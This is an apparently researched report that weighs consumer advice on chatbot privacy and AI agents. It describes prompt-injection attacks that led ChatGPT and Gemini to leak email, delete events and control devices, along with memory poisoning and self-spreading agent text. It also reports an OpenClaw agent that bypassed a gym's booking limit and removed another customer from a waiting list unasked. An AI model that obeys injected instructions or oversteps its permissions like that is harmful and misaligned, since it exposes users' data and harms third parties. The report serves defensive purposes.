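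Using a separate machine is the most demanding step but also one of the most useful, because it keeps the agent away from the files on the owner's main computer. It doesn't protect a connected mailbox or keep malware away. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, the campaign behind most of the malicious skills in February particularly targeted people who ran OpenClaw on dedicated, always-on computers such as Mac minis. A password stealer on such a machine can steal little if the owner has never signed in to personal accounts there, but nearly everything if he has connected his main mailbox and saved his passwords in the browser.

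The advice is well supported for someone who would otherwise install OpenClaw on the family computer, provided that the new machine also gets its own accounts. People without a second computer could run OpenClaw in a virtual machine on their existing one. IMDA cautions that this may not isolate the agent enough because containers share parts of the host's operating system, but that concern applies less to virtual machines, which run their own operating systems. A virtual machine is probably a reasonable compromise for a hobbyist, and much better than no separation.

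Singapore's list for individuals omits an easy precaution, which is to set a spending cap with the language model's provider. OpenClaw usually accesses its model through an API key, a code that charges usage to the key owner's account, and infostealers look for such keys. Okta mentions a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill after a theft of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers offer spending caps, which also limit the bill if the agent gets stuck and keeps running.

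## Deciding what to tell a chatbot

Nearly all chatbot guides tell people not to share personal, medical or financial details with chatbots, and some say to type only what you would post publicly. Advisers give different reasons. Get Safe Online warns that details "could be revealed to other people using generative AI or search tools", while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and IMDA worry that criminals could compromise a tool and use what they find for fraud.

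A detail typed into a chatbot can get out in at least six ways:

- Another user extracts it from a model that trained on the conversation.
- The user creates a public link to the conversation, and strangers find it.
- The provider's staff or contractors read it.
- A court or government agency obtains it.
- Criminals break into the provider's systems.
- A thief gets into the user's account, or a malicious browser extension copies the conversation.

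Some of these are far more likely than others, and a precaution that stops one may do nothing about the rest.

### Extraction from a trained model

Many providers use some of their customers' conversations to train new models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, rather than storing the text in a file the model can look up. Most passages leave no recoverable trace, but sometimes a model memorizes one, meaning that its weights encode the text closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Getting a model to reproduce memorized text is called extraction. In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

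*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes the early experiments. Researchers who could only send prompts to a model extracted hundreds of passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones. Later work showed that larger models memorize more, and that models are more likely to memorize passages that appear many times in the training data. In 2023, another team extracted training text from ChatGPT.

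More recent commercial models can still reproduce long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, though they had to bypass the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models first. These models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

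Experiments with famous novels reveal little about what happens to private conversations, because copies and quotations of the novels are all over the web. The researchers also knew how each book began, and mostly chose books that an open model had already memorized. Even so, most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

Personal details are harder to extract than books. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three older open models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. When given the 100 tokens before a detail in its training data, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Most of these successes were closer to guesswork than memory, because the prompt contained clues such as the person's name and employer, or a fax number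 one digit different from the phone number. Without such clues, the success rate fell to almost zero.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found a similar problem with short passages. They compared Wikipedia text that a model had trained on with text written later, and calculated that about 24% of apparent ten-token extractions were false positives. They also showed that a model can memorize a passage but be very unlikely to reveal it. In tests on books, they detected memorization even when the model had about a one in 10²⁷ chance of producing the passage.

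#### The closest test of a leaked conversation

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, came closest to testing what Get Safe Online describes. They turned real medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer chatbot conversations and added invented names, email addresses and other details. They then trained a small open model on these conversations and tried to recover the details of particular people. The table gives the results for the medical conversations. An attempt counts as successful if the right answer was among the attacker's best guesses.

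| Detail | Attacker knows the name, 5 guesses | Attacker knows the name, 50 guesses | Attacker also knows the rest of the conversation, 50 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.9% |
| City | 2.5% | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| Date of birth | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Training on conversations can therefore leak details about the people in them. But some of the guesses would have been right anyway, since many email addresses contain their owner's name. The experiment also favoured the attacker. The researchers repeated each invented person's details across conversations and put them in the chatbot's replies, which this kind of training teaches a model to produce. The attack also needed the model's probabilities for each possible token, which ordinary chatbot apps don't show.

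*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models could also memorize details that appear only in what the user types, and that none of four defences removed the risk. But *Hubble* (2025), which planted conversations in the training data of several models, found no simple link between memorizing a conversation and revealing who had it. The models that memorized the conversations most strongly gave a lower probability to the correct description of the user.

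Someone could therefore, in principle, extract a stranger's details from a chatbot, but there seems to be no public case of this happening to a ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini user whose conversation was used for training. Withholding symptoms or contract terms for this reason is overcautious, especially since users can opt out of training instead.

### Shared links

Much better evidence supports Get Safe Online's warning about search tools. When someone uses a chatbot's "share" button, the provider typically puts a copy of the conversation on a web page that anyone with the address can open. Search engines have repeatedly listed these pages.

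In August 2025, *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations. They included what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and questions about relationships, as well as many requests for LinkedIn posts. Users had ticked a box to make the conversations "discoverable", but TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* argues that the box explained the consequences poorly. OpenAI soon removed the option.

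Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, some about medical or psychological problems. Search engines also indexed Claude conversations in July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, these reportedly included names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Removing pages from Google doesn't remove every copy. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes shared conversations that anyone could read on the Internet Archive.

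These are counts of conversations, not victims. Users had chosen to share the conversations, though many probably meant to show them to only one person. Even if each of the 100,000 ChatGPT conversations came from a different user, those users would make up about one in 8,000 of the service's reported 800 million weekly users at around that time.

Providers now discourage search engines from indexing shared chats but can't guarantee privacy. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that anyone with a link from a personal account can open it, and that users can't restrict it to particular people or set an expiry date. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* says the company asks search engines not to list these chats, but that archives and other third parties may still copy them. It advises users to "treat a public link as public". That advice is well supported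 and easy to follow, since someone who wants to show a friend an answer can usually paste it into a message.

People who have shared conversations can find and delete the links in their settings. Bitdefender, a security company, warned that deleting the original ChatGPT conversation would leave the public copy online. But under OpenAI's current policy, deleting the conversation also removes its link, although copies other people saved will remain.

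### Staff, courts and thieves

According to OpenAI, authorized staff and contractors may read conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Users can opt out only of the use of their conversations to improve models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers read a subset of conversations, and that Google disconnects these from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Neither company says what share of conversations its reviewers read.

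Both companies ask users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. But OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* cites help with navigating the health system as one of the main benefits of its models. Users who never mentioned their health could get little of that help.

Government demands for conversations are rare but growing. OpenAI received 13 requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, when it disclosed data from 84 accounts, or about one for every ten million weekly users. It received 146 requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic received only two in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts.

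These figures don't include demands from opponents in a lawsuit or chats that investigators get from the user. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 US cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. One defendant, Bradley Heppner, had used Claude to draft notes for his defence against securities fraud charges. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered him to hand them over. The advice to ask a lawyer before discussing a case with a chatbot is well supported for someone who is facing charges or expects a lawsuit.

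Courts can also obtain the conversations of people who have nothing to do with a case. In its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had randomly sampled from the period between December 2022 and November 2024. In January 2026, a judge upheld the order to produce them, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI says it first ran them through a process meant to remove or mask personal information, and restricted how the newspaper's side could use them. The risk to any one user is probably small, but the process could miss a name or an unusual story.

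Break-ins at a chatbot provider are the hardest threat to quantify. A single break-in could expose millions of people's conversations, so we can't infer much about the risk from a few years without a disaster. Stolen accounts are easier to estimate, since IBM's count of exposed ChatGPT logins came to about one per 2,700 users in 2025.

### What the privacy settings do

Advisers often recommend changing a chatbot's settings. The main options work roughly as follows, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice.

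| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of training | Use of future conversations to train models | Saved conversations, and staff access for safety, support and legal reasons |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Training on the conversation; in ChatGPT, also new memories and an entry in the history | A copy for up to 30 days at OpenAI, or 72 hours at Google |
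| Deleting a conversation | Anyone with the login from reading it in the history; OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase their copies within 30 days | Memories saved from it, and copies that the provider keeps for legal or security reasons |
| Turning off memory | Use of remembered details to personalize answers | The conversations themselves, and their use for training |

There are some exceptions that users may not expect:

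- *Feedback can override the training opt-out.* If a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google may use the previous 24 hours of conversations when someone submits feedback, and keep them for up to three years.
- *Opting out doesn't undo past training.* Anthropic stops using old conversations for future training, but can't remove them from models it has already trained. It may keep the data of users who allow training for up to five years, without their names attached.
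- *Deletion can come too late.* Google keeps conversations that a human has reviewed for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Anthropic keeps those that its systems flag as violating its rules for up to two years. In 2025, a court order in the New York Times case also made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted.
- *Memories are separate from conversations.* OpenAI says that users who want ChatGPT to forget something should delete both the saved memory and the conversation it came from. A temporary chat can also draw on existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalized version.

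*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examines a subtler leak that memory can cause. If a chatbot remembers that its user is pregnant, that fact might influence an unrelated text it writes for her enough for a reader to guess it.

The training opt-out is worth using because it takes about a minute and has no downside for the user. Training is on by default in ChatGPT's personal plans. But opting out mainly addresses the extraction of chats from a trained model and some human review, so advice that presents it as a way to keep conversations private is incomplete. It does not protect saved chats, such as years of medical questions, from a thief who steals the user's login.

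Temporary chats and deletion offer more protection against thieves, break-ins and later court orders, because they leave less to find. They are particularly useful to someone whose partner or relative might look through their phone. However, the user loses the record, and the chatbot can't refer back to it. The Gradient Institute mentions this loss of context when it suggests incognito chats.

### What people lose by withholding details

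The Singaporean agencies acknowledge that people share more because doing so makes the tools more useful. But no study seems to have measured how much worse a chatbot's answers get when users follow the advice to share less.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe needs to mention any kidney disease, pregnancy or other medicines, since each could change the answer. A tenant who wants to leave early needs to supply the clause on ending the lease. Without these details, the chatbot can at best give a general answer or ask for the missing information, and at worst it may confidently give an answer that is wrong for that person.

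The break-even formula can roughly estimate the value of this caution. If a person would pay $1,000 to keep a thief from reading a medical conversation, the expected loss at IBM's rate of exposed logins is about 37 cents a year. Adding a 1% yearly chance of a break-in that exposed the conversation, an invented figure, would raise the total to only about $10. A useful answer about a medicine or a lease could easily be worth more than that.

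The trade-off is different for someone who could lose a job, a court case or custody of a child if the conversation got out. It is also different for details that don't improve the answer. A chatbot can explain a bill or draft a complaint without a password, one-time code, full card number or identity card number, and a thief could use these immediately, so advice never to type them is well supported.

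### Replacing names and numbers

Users can describe their problem and leave out only what identifies them. The tenant can paste the lease with "LANDLORD" and "ADDRESS" in place of the real name and address, and the patient can give her age and medicines without her name or date of birth. The answer should be almost as good, because it rarely depends on who the people are.

This works well against some threats and badly against others:

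- If a shared conversation turns up in a search engine, strangers may read about the illness without learning whose it is.
- Reviewers and lawyers who receive conversations without account details have less chance of working out who wrote them.
- Extraction becomes less useful, because the attack that Furukawa and Oprea tested starts with a person's name and looks for details connected to it.
- A thief who has stolen the account usually knows whose it is, and so does a government agency that demands a particular user's data. Deleting sensitive conversations helps more in these cases.

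Placeholders also protect other people, such as a friend whose illness the user is asking about. But a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job can together still identify someone. Uploaded documents take more work to anonymize than typed questions, since a medical letter may have the patient's name and number on every page. It is often easier to copy out the relevant paragraph.

The advice to "never share personal, medical or financial details" is therefore too cautious for most people. The stricter rule, to type only what you would post publicly, would rule out many of the questions that chatbots are most useful for. The Gradient Institute's advice is better because it allows people to share sensitive information if they understand the provider's rights over it and are comfortable with them. It would be better still if it distinguished details the answer depends on, such as symptoms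 and contract terms, from those it doesn't need, such as names and numbers. Advice about what to type is also incomplete for people who use an agent, because an agent connected to their mailbox can read the same details there.

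## Giving an agent access to accounts and taking it away

A mailbox used for years often holds most of what chatbot guides tell people not to type, such as test results, bank letters and contracts. An agent connected to the mailbox can read all of it. Singapore's November advisory therefore tells people to connect only the accounts a task needs, start with a secondary email account, prefer read-only access, and leave banking, healthcare and government accounts unconnected. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

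### Attacks through email, invitations and documents

In the attack that OpenAI says worked 50% of the time in testing, the user had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT. The user asked for "deep research", a long search through many sources, on the day's emails about a new employee, and one of those emails came from the attacker.

The details match an attack that the security company Radware tried on ChatGPT with a connected Gmail account and access to the web. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), ChatGPT took names, addresses and other private information from the mailbox and sent it to a website the attacker controlled, without the user clicking on anything. The simplest version worked about half the time, and refined versions worked considerably more often. ChatGPT made the web request from OpenAI's own servers, so an employer watching its own network would have seen nothing unusual.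 Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

Google's Gemini had similar weaknesses. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked it through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The user only had to ask Gemini about recent messages, meetings or files, which caused it to read the attacker's text. The researchers carried out 14 attacks on their own accounts, in which they got Gemini to do things like:

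- leak the user's emails and details of meetings
- delete events from the calendar
- store hostile text in its long-term memory
- open the windows and turn on the boiler in an apartment
- start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google then added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detectors for injected text. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical". The attacks had no real victims, but the researchers had filmed them working on the live product.

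Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and thought that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. These ratings don't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks, because the likelihood score averages six factors that all measure how easy an attack would be, such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs.

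Attackers can also get data from a connected account without sending the user a hostile message. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the company Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could make Claude in Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude in Chrome waited for a click before running certain built-in tasks but didn't check that the click came from a person. Manifold considered the flaw more serious for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the accounts silently.

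Other flaws were in the services themselves. *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a leak between ChatGPT accounts that the researchers thought worth investigating despite some caveats. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published two months later, reports a chain of flaws that let a single malicious web page expose a Muse user's chats. Even careful users can't fix such flaws, but they can limit how much data is available to steal.

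### Why limiting access works

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for the current task. Its main advantage is that it works even if nobody notices the attack, because a hijacked agent can't open an account it has no access to. An approval request, by contrast, helps only if the user reads it, and a detector helps only if it flags the injected text.

This makes the advice unusually easy to justify with the break-even formula. If the user never connects an account, the advice prevents nearly all the harm an agent could do there, so *e* is close to 100%. If the user also has no task for the agent in that account, the cost *c* is close to zero. The advice is then worth following at almost any value of *p*, which matters because nobody has measured *p* for personal agents.

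For accounts the agent does need, users can often limit the possible loss. Singapore's agencies suggest giving access to specific folders instead of everything, and regularly removing permissions the agent no longer needs, according to AsiaOne. Someone who connects a calendar to plan one trip can disconnect it when the trip is booked. This takes a minute or two, as does reconnecting the calendar if the agent needs it later.

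Limiting access also prevents some harm that involves no attacker. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, describes a Meta employee whose Muse sent her personal phone a reminder to answer a Signal message from her sister. Signal encrypts messages in transit, but encryption doesn't protect them from software that can read them after they arrive. The employee lost no money, but she evidently hadn't expected Muse to see the message.

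Users who accept whatever an agent requests during setup may not realize how much access they have given it. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* quotes IMDA's case study on OpenClaw as saying that broader access "should be an intentional decision" and not an overlooked default.

Developers also apply least privilege inside their products. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Muse's virtual machine keeps the agent separate from the real logins for connected services. An attacker who tricks the agent may be able to use a mailbox through it but shouldn't be able to steal the login. Meta also pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests it doesn't expect such attacks to be easy.

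A flaw in the virtual machine could still expose the data from every connected service. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reports that an outside researcher found a flaw in September that could have let an attacker into a user's machine, and that Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A user who had connected only a calendar would have risked much less than one who had also connected a mailbox.

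The advice to connect only what a task needs is well supported. The more specific tips that usually come with it have more gaps.

### Read-only access

An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't send messages from it, delete anything or change its settings. This rules out some serious harm, such as fraudulent emails to the user's friends. The restriction is also only a minor inconvenience for someone who mostly wants summaries, since they can write or send the replies themselves.

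But an agent with read-only access to a mailbox may have other ways to send information out. In Radware's attack, ChatGPT needed only to read the mail and open a web page. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) sensibly warns readers against letting Claude send email without approval, but that wouldn't have stopped this leak because ChatGPT didn't send any email.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta" and lists its three parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data to the attacker. They resemble OpenAI's sources and sinks, with private data listed separately. A mailbox contains both private letters and messages from strangers, so an agent that reads one already has the first two parts, and web access gives it the third.

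Displaying an image can be enough to leak private data. Radware describes earlier research on the EchoLeak flaw, in which the request for an image carried private data to a Microsoft Teams address that the organization had approved as safe. That address then passed the request on to the attacker.

Advice to prefer read-only access is therefore incomplete unless it includes checking whether the agent can browse the web, load outside images or send messages from another account. A person who wants a summary of their mail can turn off web access for that task, if the settings allow it. Malicious instructions in an email could still distort the summary, but an attacker would find it much harder to get the mail out.

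### Secondary email accounts and password resets

A new email account is a good place to try out an agent because it contains little that the agent could leak. The user can forward travel bookings, receipts or newsletters there and leave everything else in the main account. A hostile email may still reach the agent, but it can't expose the years of correspondence kept in the main account.

Giving an agent access to the main inbox may also put the user's other accounts at risk, because many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. If a hijacked agent passed such a link to an attacker, the attacker might be able to take over a shopping or social media account, even if the user had kept the agent out of it. None of the demonstrations described here went that far, but the attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini did extract private email.

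Whoever controls the email address that receives password resets can often control the account. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that thieves stole Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on an account and then requesting a password reset. The thieves didn't use a personal agent or a connected mailbox. They could also request resets for accounts with two-factor authentication, but couldn't take those accounts over.

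A second factor from an app or passkey is therefore useful for someone who connects their main inbox. A code sent to the same inbox would be much less useful, because the agent could read it along with the reset link.

The advice to start an agent on a secondary email account is well supported, as long as that account isn't the recovery address for anything important. It would be harder to defend as a permanent rule for everyone, because forwarding messages to it takes time to set up, and an agent that sees only selected messages may miss an unexpected one that matters.

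### Banking, health and government accounts

The case for keeping agents out of these accounts is strongest where the agent could do something hard to undo, such as transferring money, changing a tax return or cancelling surgery. The user usually gives up little, because most people make only a few important transactions a month in these accounts and can do them themselves. An agent that shops with a separate payment card doesn't need to log in to the bank.

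Read-only access to a bank account is less dangerous, because it can expose someone's income and spending but can't be used to empty the account. Someone who struggles to keep track of subscriptions could reasonably decide that a spending review is worth this risk, especially if they disconnect the account afterwards. The blanket advice is well supported for access that lets an agent act, but probably overcautious for a temporary, read-only connection.

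The advice also leaves a gap, because clinics may email test results and banks may email statements. Someone who follows the advice but connects the mailbox where these arrive gives the agent much of the same information. Keeping such messages in a folder the agent can't open would help, but not every service and agent offers that setting.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, tries to block the last step of a data theft instead of detecting the attacker's text. OpenAI launched it for organizations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Eligible users on both free and paid plans can turn it on.

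When ChatGPT opens a live web page, the request can carry private information to the page's owner. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages instead, so no request reaches an attacker's website. Fixed rules enforce this restriction, and an injected instruction can't make the model override it. Willison thinks this is the right approach because it doesn't rely on another AI system that an attacker might also manipulate.

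The setting has a considerable cost. For personal accounts, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives the following restrictions:

- Web searches use only stored pages, so results may be old or missing.
- Deep research and agent mode don't work.
- ChatGPT can't download files or retrieve images from the web, and may not display images in ordinary answers.
- Connected apps lose live access to outside services, and can't make changes there, where this conflicts with the mode's protections.
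- ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping-agent features are unavailable.

In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files and generate images. Memory, conversation sharing and the use of conversations for training don't change. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also keeps its network access. The list doesn't mention Dots, so Lockdown Mode may not cover them.

OpenAI acknowledges that the mode can't guarantee that no data will leak, and that an injected instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. It hasn't published an attack success rate with the mode on. But the mode would have blocked Radware's attack at two points, because it prevents ChatGPT from running deep research and from contacting the attacker's website.

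In February, OpenAI said most users didn't need Lockdown Mode, which seems right for everyday use. Anyone who wants an agent to handle their email would lose most of that help with the mode on. The mode makes more sense for someone who uploads medical records or a legal file and asks questions about them, because that task rarely needs the live web. Users can leave it on and turn it off for a single chat, which suits people who often handle sensitive documents. They should avoid turning it off in a chat that already contains such a document.

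Willison also points out that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies ordinary ChatGPT lacks robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI makes a similar point less directly in *Elevated Risk labels*, which explains that some features carry a warning because the industry hasn't yet fully addressed their risks, particularly prompt injection. OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties and says people should turn them on only if they understand and accept the risk.

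### Is "low-risk tasks only" overcautious?

The Australian Signals Directorate has a reasonable case for being this strict:

- *The threat may be growing faster than researchers can measure it.* The best search for injections on the web used data from October 2025. By August 2026, criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.
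- *Some harm is permanent.* A user can't make a stranger forget a medical letter.
- *Many people won't manage the alternative.* Choosing folders, permissions and sending rights for each account takes skill, and the Dutch study of smart devices found that people often thought they had changed a setting when they hadn't. "Don't use it for anything sensitive" is much easier to remember.
- *The companies themselves expect failures.* Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and that letting it run unattended with employees' inboxes and calendars didn't always go to plan.
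- *Other people may suffer too.* The customer whom the agent removed from a gym's waiting list hadn't agreed to any risk.

The gym case also shows a weakness in the advice. Most people would call booking a gym class a low-risk, non-sensitive task, so a user who followed the rule would probably have given the agent the same job. The agent caused the problem because it could change other people's bookings and didn't ask first. The Directorate's other recommendations, to avoid giving agents broad access and to approve their actions, deal with that problem better.

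Radware's attack was set off by a kind of request that sounds harmless, summarizing the day's email. The danger came from what data ChatGPT could reach and where it could send that data, which someone thinking mainly about the task may overlook.

The rule could also cost people a lot. Suppose an agent saves its user 10 minutes a week on email, which is worth about $173 a year at $20 an hour. If the only danger were a $1,000 loss, avoiding the agent would be worthwhile only when the yearly chance of that loss was above 17%. For a $10,000 loss, the threshold would be 1.7%.

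Nobody knows whether a typical user is above or below these thresholds. In the earlier, invented example of one malicious email a month, the yearly chance of a successful attack could be from 1.2% to 72%, and many successful attacks would cost their victims far less than $1,000. Reducing the agent's access would lower the expected loss while keeping some of the benefit.

For most adults, the advice to use agents for "low-risk tasks only" is overcautious if it means keeping them away from ordinary email, because the benefit is lost and there is no count of victims to weigh against it. That assessment could change if criminals start succeeding on a large scale. The advice is also incomplete, since a harmless task can go wrong when the agent has too much access. It remains well supported for people with confidential sources, people responsible for others' records, and anyone who couldn't cope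 with having their mailbox exposed.

### When an attack stays in memory

An injected instruction usually stops working when the conversation ends, because the model no longer has the text in its input. But if the injection leads the assistant to save a false fact or a standing instruction to memory, the software may add that entry to later conversations, even after the user deletes the email that contained the injection. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on Gemini's long-term memory.

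Agents that keep their own instructions in editable files have a similar weakness. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL published experiments with text that copied itself from one agent's files to another's. The text could spread through both a simulated team of six coding agents and a chain of paired agents modelled on OpenClaw. Adding a one-paragraph warning to the agents' instructions reduced the spread to near zero. The Hacker News' *AI Safety* page summarizes the work.

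The researchers also looked through archived posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such text but no successes. Attacks on memory are well demonstrated but seem rare, so most people have little reason to inspect their agent's memory every day. But checking it after a suspected attack takes only a few minutes and may reveal something the other recovery steps would miss.

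### Why a new password is not enough

People have learned to change their password when something goes wrong with an account. With an agent, whether this helps depends on the cause.

| What happened | What a new password does | What else the user needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions misled the agent | Doesn't address the cause, because nobody stole a password | Stop the agent, disconnect the account and check its memory |
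| A thief learned the password | Stops him from logging in with it again | End his open sessions and check the account's recovery details |
| Malware copied passwords or login tokens | Helps only after the malware is gone | Clean the device first, then end sessions |
| The provider's software had a flaw | Usually nothing | Disconnect accounts until the provider has repaired it |

The first row is the least familiar. When someone connects Gmail to an agent, Google typically asks them to sign in and then gives the agent's provider a token that allows certain kinds of access, so the provider doesn't need the password. Not all services cancel these tokens when the user changes the password, so removing the connection itself is safer.

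ChatGPT's Active Sessions page can help when someone has stolen a login. It lists the devices signed in to the account, with their approximate locations and sign-in times, and lets users end one session or all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that signing out everywhere can take up to 30 minutes, that the page doesn't track sessions in third-party apps, and that it isn't available for accounts that use single sign-on, where another login system handles the sign-in. Ending a session removes a person or device from ChatGPT, but users who want to remove ChatGPT's access to their mailbox have to disconnect Gmail.

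### What to do after a suspected attack

Singapore's agencies advise users whose agent behaves unexpectedly to stop it, disconnect the affected accounts, change passwords and look for unauthorized activity, in that order, according to AsiaOne. This is much better than only changing a password, and the order is sensible because the first steps prevent further damage. The agencies also tell users to review what an agent remembers, but as privacy advice, not as a response to an attack.

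A fuller sequence for a consumer would be:

1. *Stop the agent.* Closing the app may not be enough, since Muse and Dots run in the cloud. The user should cancel the current task and pause any scheduled ones.
2. *Disconnect the affected accounts.* It is best to do this in the agent's settings and then check the email or storage service's own list of connected apps, in case the connection is still there.
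3. *Save the evidence.* Screenshots of the agent's activity history and the suspicious message could help a bank or the provider work out what happened.
4. *End unfamiliar sessions and secure the login.* This is the time to change the password, from a device without malware, and to check the recovery address and second factor.
5. *Delete suspicious memories, instructions and files.* Disconnecting a mailbox stops the agent from reading new mail, but copies may remain in its workspace. An OpenClaw user who can't tell which files are safe may need to set it up again from scratch.
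6. *Check what the agent changed.* This includes sent and deleted messages, calendar events, purchases and shared files. Mail rules deserve particular attention, because a rule that forwards messages to a stranger will keep working after the agent has gone.

Most of these steps take a few minutes, and someone whose agent only made a mistake with a booking won't need them all. Someone who suspects that private email has leaked should also consider what it contained, replace any password that arrived by email, and tell the bank about any exposed card details.

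Radware's experiment showed that a user may never find out that an attack took place, so it is worth routinely removing an agent's access to accounts. Once the agent has lost access to an account, nothing new can leak from that account through the agent.

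## Instructing, watching and approving an agent

An agent can misuse even the few accounts it needs, because an attacker misleads it or because it misjudges what its user wants. To prevent this, advisers mainly recommend five things: giving the agent narrow instructions, sending it only to trusted sites, having it browse while logged out, watching it work, and approving important actions one at a time.

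### The gym-booking incident

The Australian incident behind the government's August notice involved no attacker. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes how a man the press called Andrew asked his OpenClaw agent to book his morning workouts. The agent found a way round the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent tried removing the person at the top, and the booking system allowed it, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked the agent to put the other customer back, it said it couldn't.

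The booking system was also at fault because it didn't check whether someone cancelling a place was entitled to do so. The Australian Signals Directorate says that software flaws, ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make such behaviour more likely.

The story depends largely on Andrew's account, and many online commenters were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to do this. However, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) compares the incident with dozens of others in which agents improvised ways to reach goals that people had set.

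### Narrow instructions

OpenAI warns against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. This is plausible, since an attacker's instruction to forward a bank statement could pass for one of the actions needed. Researchers have also tested the idea.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted test tasks by how much the agent had to rely on outside content, rather than the user's request, to determine what to do. The table shows how often a standard injection succeeded against two older models without added defences.

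| What the request leaves open | Example | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one given here | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Some details | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| The action itself | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 87.5% | 83.3% |

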